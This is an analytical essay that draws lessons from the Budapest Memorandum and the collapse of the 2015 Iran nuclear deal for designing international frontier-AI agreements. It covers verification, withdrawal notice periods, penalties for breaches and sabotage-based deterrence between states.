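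The missiles were poorly suited to deterring Russia, however, since they had been designed to hit the United States. Budjeryn notes that their ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more meant they could have threatened little in Russia except distant cities such as Vladivostok. The bombers carried cruise missiles that could have reached Moscow, but the warheads for those missiles were in the bunkers, without firing devices. The tactical weapons, which were the most useful against a neighbour, had left Ukraine by May 1992.

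Ukrainian officials examined the question themselves soon after independence. Officers of the rocket army told them that warheads lasted no more than 10 to 15 years and that many would expire by the end of the 1990s. Ukraine could not make new ones. It had no supply of tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's power and decays over time, and no test site. Building what was missing would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, while the economy was collapsing. The government kept this review quiet, possibly because it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position.

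Ukraine would also have lost Western aid and recognition if it had kept the arsenal, and Russia might have acted before Ukraine had a working force. Ukraine therefore gave up a good bargaining chip and the materials for a possible future deterrent, rather than a deterrent it could use in 1994. One can still make the weaker complaint that Ukraine might have obtained more for the 1,900 warheads on its soil if it had held out longer, but it had little money and was negotiating with two nuclear powers that both wanted the weapons gone.

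### Did the memorandum fail?

The memorandum was part of a deal that removed all nuclear weapons from Ukraine. It did not protect Ukraine, although its text never committed anyone to defend the country. Leonid Kuchma, who signed as Ukraine's president, told Averre that the agreement was not doomed to fail. He said Ukraine had to rely on "faith in established rules" and could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Putin.

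Hoffman concludes in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* that governments should stop using security assurances to persuade states to disarm. Hoffman also points out that Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances as Ukraine on the same day. Kazakhstan shares a very long border with Russia and has not been invaded. Since the wording was the same, the difference must come mainly from what Russia's leaders wanted in each country and what they thought they could get. Such assurances do little to stop a state that is willing to break them.

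Governments will probably keep using assurances anyway, because few are willing to promise to fight for another state. An assurance can still clarify what would count as a breach and give allies a reason to help afterwards. A state that accepts an assurance should assume it may have to defend itself, and should ask for weapons and training while it still has something to trade.

### Guarantees in the 2026 peace talks

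Ukraine's negotiators now face the same question about wording. Averre reported in December 2026 that Jared Kushner, one of President Trump's envoys, had said a peace deal could include "Article 5-style security guarantees". Kuchma wants the text to specify who would do what, and in what circumstances. Soldatenko (2025) had already argued in *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum* that any ceasefire should supply the guarantees missing from the 1994 memorandum.

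Russia's demands would leave little room for security guarantees for Ukraine. Moscow wants Ukraine to give up the four eastern regions and stay out of NATO. It also rejects any foreign troops in Ukraine and wants NATO to pull its forces in eastern Europe back to where they were in 1997. Pifer thinks guarantees that met these conditions would be meaningless. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who worked on arms treaties, told Averre that Russia has security concerns of its own and wants an arrangement under which nobody can attack it. Pifer sees some room for agreement on limiting intermediate-range missiles.

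The Budapest Memorandum is a standard reference in this debate, especially for Ukrainians. On its 32nd anniversary, 5 December 2026, Kyrylo Budanov called it an extremely costly lesson while commenting on the peace talks, according to TSN's *Україна засвоїла надзвичайно дорогий урок* (2026). Clinton wrote the same day that Ukraine had kept its word and had every right to expect the other signers to keep theirs (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine kept its word* (2026)). The parties to the talks had not agreed on a text by then.

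### What other governments may conclude

*The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (Högklint, 2025), a paper from a Dutch think tank, argues that the present system "rewards proliferators and imperils adherents". It contrasts Ukraine, Libya and Iran, which accepted limits and were later attacked, with North Korea, which extracted oil and sanctions relief while building nuclear weapons and has not faced a serious attempt at regime change.

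Högklint proposes offering states that disarm binding security guarantees, the protection of an ally's nuclear weapons, or extensive conventional military support. Legislatures should ratify agreements and review any decision to withdraw, so that the promises outlast a single government.

The pattern is real, but the four cases make it look stronger than it is. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Kazakhstan gave up weapons or weapons options and nobody invaded them. Iran had exceeded the agreed limits for years before the bombing, so it was not attacked while complying. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent every attack. Iran fired missiles at nuclear-armed Israel in 2024. Högklint's argument is strongest for states with a powerful, hostile neighbour and no ally committed to defending them. Those states have the best reasons to want a bomb, and a government that reads the record as Högklint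 does will demand more in return for restraint.

### Five fears about an AI agreement

A party that limits its frontier AI would fear for its own security. Some reassurances are self-enforcing, because the party giving them would lose more than it gained by breaking them or would be physically unable to break them. Others are only promises, like those in the Budapest Memorandum.

| Fear | Possible reassurance | Does it enforce itself? |
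|---|---|---|
| The rival races ahead in secret | Inspections, with sealed chips that each side could restart | Mostly, if cheating comes to light early enough |
| The rival uses its lead in war or cyberattacks | A pledge of restraint | No |
| | Help with repairing software flaws | Yes, for the flaws repaired |
| The rival sabotages data centres | A mutual pledge not to attack listed sites | Partly, while both have similar sites to lose |
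| The rival exploits economic dependence | Supplies that each side needs from the other | Yes, until one of them finds another source |
| Inspectors steal secrets | Equipment that lets only a yes or no leave the site | Yes, if the equipment works |

Fear of a secret race is the most obvious obstacle. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who worked on international rules against money laundering, suggests in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two governments agree on warning signs instead of a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. These could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI, or a sudden increase in computing. If one appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

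Inspectors could check some of these signs from chip records. Others, such as how much of its research a company has automated, are hard to see from outside, so the party closest to the danger would be reporting on itself, and the reassurance would again be only a promise. Before either side could rely on such a trigger, broad goals for AI governance would have to be turned into concrete claims that another country can check. Shih and colleagues look at how to do this.

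A pledge not to use an AI lead in war would be as easy to break as the second Budapest promise. Sharing defences would be better. If the leader's models found thousands of flaws in software that runs power grids and hospitals in both countries, the leader could share the fixes, and its rival would stay protected against those flaws even if relations later collapsed. But the leader could keep the flaws most useful for attack to itself, and its next model would find new ones.

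In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them. The pledge is easier to believe because each could retaliate in kind. Rivals in AI could make the same agreement about data centres, and would need to exchange lists for inspections anyway. But the lists would also help an attacker choose targets. A country with a few very large data centres would have more to fear than one with many small ones, especially if its rival treats sabotage as a way to enforce the limits.

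Ukraine's experience with Russian gas shows that mutual dependence can restrain a stronger country, but not always permanently. Russia sometimes reduced its gas deliveries to Ukraine in the 1990s, but Pifer notes that it had to be careful, because more than 80% of the gas it sold to western and central Europe passed through Ukrainian pipelines. In 2011 Russia opened a pipeline under the Baltic Sea that bypassed Ukraine. China's dependence on American chips and America's dependence on Chinese rare earths could restrain both countries in a similar way. Both governments are trying to reduce their dependence, so this protection may not last as long as the agreement.

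The leader would be the side mainly worried about theft, since its secrets are more valuable. A promise not to spy would offer little protection, and a copied secret cannot be returned. The parties could begin by inspecting older data centres that hold no frontier models, and open the others only after the inspection equipment has withstood attempts to defeat it. The weaker side would worry more about how the leader might use its lead. Negotiators could exchange stricter protection of the leader's secrets for reassurances that the weaker side could keep.

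### Why the leader's promise is the weakest

A promise is easiest to keep when breaking it would do more harm than good to the country that made it. Suppose a leading country would gain 20 from attacking its rival's networks, and there is a 60% chance that the rival could respond with damage worth 50. The expected damage is 30, so the leader keeps its promise not to attack. Its lead then grows, while the terms of the promise stay the same. An attack would now gain it 60, and the rival has only a 20% chance of responding effectively. The expected damage has fallen to 10, so the promise no longer restrains the leader.

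If a lead in AI can become decisive, the commitment problem is severe, because the leading side is most tempted to break its promises just when nobody can punish it for doing so.

The United States and Britain were strong enough to arm Ukraine, and did, although the memorandum did not require them to. If the United States or China fell far behind the other in AI, no third country could give it comparable help. But both have nuclear weapons, and as long as those can survive an attack, even a large AI lead would not let one country dictate to the other. That protection would weaken if AI helped the country ahead find the other's missile submarines or disable its command systems.

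The weaker side therefore needs reassurance in a form it can keep or use without the leader's later consent, and needs it before the gap becomes too wide. Repaired software and a reserve of sealed chips on its own territory would both qualify. Amodei's plan for pacing offers China neither. China would have to rely on American restraint as Ukraine relied on Russia's, and Chinese negotiators know that Russia later invaded.

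## Keeping the agreement alive through violations and changes of government

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal worked hardest on detecting cheating by Iran. But the United States stopped keeping the deal first, in May 2018. Acton points out that three months earlier, President Trump's director of national intelligence had said publicly that Iran was complying. Since then Iran has abandoned the deal's limits, the United States and Israel have fought two wars against it, and inspectors have lost track of its most highly enriched uranium.

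### One president's promise

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. In 2015 Republicans held 54 of the 100 seats and opposed the Iran nuclear deal. President Obama therefore made it an unsigned political commitment, which American law did not oblige a later president to keep. Congress could still have blocked it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 they needed.

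In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a nuclear agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The UN Security Council later endorsed the deal and ended UN sanctions, but American sanctions did more damage to Iran's economy, and most of those remained law. Obama waived them for a few months at a time, so a successor could bring them back by not renewing the waivers.

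Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal covered neither Iran's missiles nor its support for armed groups abroad. He reimposed American sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018.

### What Europe could not replace

Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal and tried to preserve Iran's trade. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions. But Washington could bar any firm that dealt with Iran from the American financial system, and most large European companies did far more business in the United States than in Iran. The French oil company Total left a big Iranian gas project, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90% of the company's financing.

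In January 2019 France, Germany and the UK set up a company called INSTEX to let businesses trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023. The EU's trade with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019, and Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to well under a million. The European governments wanted to keep their promise, but most of the benefit had to come from private companies, and no government could order them to trade at a loss.

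### Iran's breaches, step by step

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the American withdrawal. In May 2019 it announced that it would exceed them in stages and reverse each step if it got the promised economic relief.

| Date | Iran's step | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeds the 300 kg stock limit and enriches to 4.5% instead of 3.67% | The United States tries to end all Iranian oil sales |
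| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment underground at Fordow | Europe fails to restore trade |
| January 2020 | Drops the limit on the number of centrifuges | An American strike kills General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20% | The killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which Iran blames on Israel |
| February 2021 | Stops applying the Additional Protocol | A deadline in a law passed after that killing |
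| April 2021 | Enriches to 60% | Sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant |
| June 2022 | Removes 27 IAEA cameras | The IAEA's board criticises Iran |

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. In the earlier sample of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, reaching 60% means removing all but about 12 atoms, seven of which are uranium-235. Removing only four more would bring the sample close to weapons grade. Iran's stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, some 36 times as much as in the whole stock the deal permitted. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). An American defence official estimated that breakout time had fallen from about a year to about 12 days by early 2023.

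President Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and Biden could not give one. The talks failed partly for that reason and partly because of disputes over an IAEA investigation and American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Still, the American withdrawal in 2018 had made any later deal harder to reach.

### How snapback worked

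Snapback is the automatic return of sanctions unless a vote is taken to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally protect Iran by vetoing new UN sanctions. The 2015 resolution that endorsed the deal turned the veto round:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council that another party was seriously breaking it.
2. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
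3. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. If the council did not pass it, six older sets of sanctions on Iran came back into force.

A complaint was supposed to go through the deal's own dispute procedure first, which took about 35 days, so the whole process could last 65 days.

The Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but 13 of the council's 15 members replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered a six-month delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The two sides did not agree, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran then abandoned an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA earlier that month.

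Snapback may have helped keep Iran within the limits until 2019, although Iran was also still hoping for the deal's economic benefits. It did not prevent the gradual breaches that followed. Snapback could only restore all the UN sanctions at once, and each breach was too small to justify ending what remained of the deal. Iran also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the Europeans triggered snapback. By the time they triggered it, American sanctions had already stopped most of the trade that UN sanctions could have restricted.

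Snapback could not deter the American withdrawal, because every sanction it restored fell on Iran. A party that stopped delivering the deal's benefits faced no automatic penalty. Two months after a war, snapback's expiry date also forced the Europeans to use their last threat within weeks or lose it.

### The strikes and the loss of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled because Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American and Iranian negotiators had been due to meet on 15 June. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the fighting lasted 12 days in all. The strikes destroyed or badly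 damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). After the short-lived memorandum of June, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). In mid-September, however, he reported that inspectors had gone six months with virtually no access, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026).

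In November 2026 the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on material like Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, but the agency had not been able to check it since the bombing in June 2025. The agency also did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the stockpile "for a year and a half".

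Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Its ambassador to the IAEA argued that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Its nuclear chief wants the IAEA to condemn the strikes before it asks for access to the damaged sites (Benari, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*, 2026). Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. This is the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes. More threats give Iran less reason to think openness would make it safer, and an attacker could use an inventory of its surviving uranium to choose targets.

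In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto new sanctions. The snapback mechanism had prevented them from vetoing the return of earlier sanctions, but it could be used only once.

Little had changed by early December. Xinhua reported on 6 December that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said diplomacy was "not closed", but the United States would have to meet seven demands or take confidence-building steps. A day later, Iran's nuclear chief said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that its leader had not authorised talks (Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026)).

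### Too weak to last, or abandoned while it worked?

Critics of the 2015 deal think its terms were bound to fail. Iran kept its centrifuges and trained staff, so it could go from 3.67% to 60% enrichment in less than two years once it chose to. Some centrifuge limits would have started to loosen in January 2026 anyway. These critics argue that Trump's withdrawal only hastened a crisis that would have come as the limits expired.

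Acton takes the opposite view, that the deal worked and Washington abandoned it. The order of events supports this. Inspectors found Iran within the main limits in May 2018, the month Washington withdrew, and Iran did not exceed them until more than a year later. The caps on enrichment and stocks would have lasted until January 2031, so if both sides had kept the deal, it would still prohibit a stock of uranium enriched to 60% today.

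The critics cannot show that the limits failed, because the deal ended before the important ones expired. They have a stronger case about the American side of the bargain. However well its inspections worked, the agreement was fragile because one new president could end it with almost no immediate penalty. Nobody knows whether the parties would have negotiated a successor before 2031, because the withdrawal took away the years in which they could have tried.

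### Binding the next government

Ratification, the obvious remedy, makes an agreement harder to enter but not much harder to leave. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. A ratified Iran deal would probably still have been more durable, because a president would have needed support from both parties to win 67 votes for it. That support would have protected the deal more than its legal form. Congress could add some protection by repealing sanctions instead of letting a president waive them, since a successor would then need a new law to restore them. But the June 2026 memorandum again offered only waivers, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

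Companies and workers who profit from an agreement may defend it. Few in the United States stood to profit from the Iran deal, because Washington kept its own trade embargo almost intact. The main exception was Boeing, which agreed in 2016 to sell Iran 80 airliners for $16.6 billion. It had delivered none when Trump cancelled its licence. An agreement on AI could create supporters faster if it immediately paid for things such as joint safety research or inspection equipment. But the companies whose training runs it limited would have the most money at stake.

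Notice periods give the other parties time to react. They vary widely, and governments have used them in different ways.

| Agreement | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day early in 1993, then claimed in 2003 that it owed only one more day |
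| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |
| Iran deal, 2015 | None | The United States stopped at once but gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind up their business |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that an agreement capping training compute require four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, the members could leave before it finished building a data centre to house them. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must help certify that it will be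 unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

The two proposals address different dangers. Finke worries that an outsider could overtake members while they are bound by their own limit, and would drop the exit clause if no such outsider existed. Scher and colleagues worry that a member could leave in order to race. Their condition would make withdrawal nearly pointless, so a government determined to race might ignore it. However long the notice period is, inspectors must also stay until its last day, because otherwise the departing country could use that time to train models in secret.

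Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless its members agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or on a two-year extension. A five-year agreement signed in 2027 would run past the American presidential handover in January 2029. The next president would have a fixed date for renegotiating it, which might make an early exit less attractive. But as that date approached, developers would stockpile chips and ideas to use once the limits ended.

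Adding guarantors helps only if they can deliver the benefit themselves. After the United States left the Iran deal, five other governments and the European Union remained to continue it, but together they could not replace American banks. A promise of hosted computing would be safer if a second country already held the chips and had the legal right to supply the computing. Since most advanced chips contain American designs or rely on American tools, the United States would have to give up its power to block that supply in advance.

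The United States could also put money at risk by depositing, say, two years of benefits with an escrow agent. A president could still withdraw, but the other side would then receive the money, provided that inspectors were reporting compliance.

### Judging an AI breach in weeks

The Europeans waited six years to punish Iran. A party to an AI agreement could not wait that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how the time to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause. It models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that both stop developing more capable AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the country behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would take 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. If it resumed after a year, it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, because it would have many more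 chips.

The model then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. If inspectors find secret work at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's example, each country values the agreement at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time and resumes the race, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. As the window shrinks, maintaining that chance takes more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

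Slow decisions shorten the agreement in this model. If the leader needs one month to respond after a discovery, the agreement lasts less than 15 months instead of 19. If the leader needs two months, it lasts about 11. The 65-day Iran procedure would therefore shorten the agreement by more than a third.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The 32% figure is also a low standard, since 68% of breakouts would still succeed. To reduce that share to 10%, a government would need six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for in the example. The model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, while Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that the exposure of secrets may be a bigger drawback.

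Another of Gan's results resembles Europe's hesitation over snapback. The penalty for cheating is a return to the race, which also endangers the country that imposes it. If racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than punish cheating by racing, and the other side knows this. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Parties therefore need penalties they would be willing to use.

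A quick procedure could begin with a temporary stop, since a developer can save a training run and resume it later. After a well-founded alarm, inspectors could have a week to examine the site, and the suspected party would leave the disputed chips idle until they finished. A standing panel could then have two more weeks to decide. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 H100s for a week would cost about $34 million. That is tolerable for a false alarm, especially if a party that raised too many had to pay for them.

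The panel would need a narrow question, such as whether a run exceeded the permitted FLOP, because deciding whether a model is dangerous would take much longer. But researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the risk it is meant to capture. The parties could have one body rule quickly on breaches of the limit and another revise the limit at regular intervals. Three weeks would still be too slow if the limit were so low that a hidden cluster could break it within days. It would be fast enough if the cluster needed most of a year to reach the limit and inspectors discovered the run in its first months.

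Penalties should also vary with the severity of the violation, so that declaring a few hundred chips late does not end the agreement. A matching response is easy to scale to the violation. If one side exceeds the training limit, the other may exceed it by the same amount, and both then return to the limit. This removes the violator's advantage without a full race, but it also lets both sides build more powerful models than they had agreed were safe.

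### Chip supply as the automatic penalty

Stopping chip deliveries is a natural penalty for a country that imports them. The penalty could be automatic if each shipment required a new certificate of compliance, since nobody would have to vote to impose it. But it takes effect slowly. If a country's stock of computing power normally doubles every six months, then after three months without new chips it has 71% of what it would have had, and after six months it has half. It can also keep using all the chips it already has.

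Hosted computing can be cut off within hours, and so could chips that need a regularly renewed licence to run at full speed. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring several countries to approve each licence, so that if one left the agreement, the others could disable its chips. One design cited by Ansari spreads thousands of small locks across a chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. But such chips are years away. Koopmanschap and Barten assess such enforcement mechanisms only for technical feasibility, and the political difficulty may be greater. Disabling a country's chips could shut down hospitals and banks along with the offending laboratory, unless the licences distinguished between data centres.

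The larger problem is that the penalty would fall on only some parties. It would suit a deal with the United Arab Emirates, whose computing power depends on American supply. China makes its own chips and has turned down many of Nvidia's, so losing deliveries would hurt it less with each passing year. Nobody could cut off the United States in the same way. China could stop exporting rare earths, but that would hurt American industry broadly before it slowed a training run. A chip penalty alone would repeat the fault of snapback, which could punish Iran but not the United States, the first party to leave. Between two rivals, matching responses and sealed reserves would probably be more reliable.

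### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states enforce restraint through a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear threat of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might use covert means or cyberattacks, and would physically attack data centres only as a last resort. No state would try to dominate the others this way, because each would expect to be sabotaged. The proposal requires no treaty, although they recommend better communication and verification to prevent mistakes.

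Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's progress to make the threat work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A state might therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Fear of being attacked first could push both sides to strike early. States that spy on rivals to monitor their progress could also steal their methods and speed up the race.

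*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that projects may become well protected against cyberattack. Deterrence would then rest on threats to bomb data centres, which is far more dangerous between nuclear powers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that such a system is stable only if each side can see the other's work and sabotage it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They think the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway and that governments should manage it.

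Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme and set it back. But the threat of attack had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60%, and the attack left the attackers knowing much less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and was about to inspect a newly declared plant. A week later it could verify neither the stockpile nor the plant. Any decision about another strike now depends on intelligence agencies' estimates of the stockpile, which inspectors used to measure.

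Sabotaging an AI project would probably leave even more uncertainty. The attacker would not know whether a copy of the weights had survived at another site, and the attacked country would have strong reasons to hide its remaining chips and expel inspectors. Iran is an imperfect comparison because it could not retaliate in kind, whereas MAIM assumes that both sides can. Attacks might be rarer if both sides can retaliate, but a mistaken attack would do more harm.

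The threat also conflicts with inspection, because the lists that inspectors need would show a rival what to sabotage. If governments pledged not to attack each other's sites, but only those declared and open to inspectors, declaring a data centre would make it safer. Negotiators would find it hard to convince governments of this, because Iran declared its Isfahan plant one day before the bombing began.
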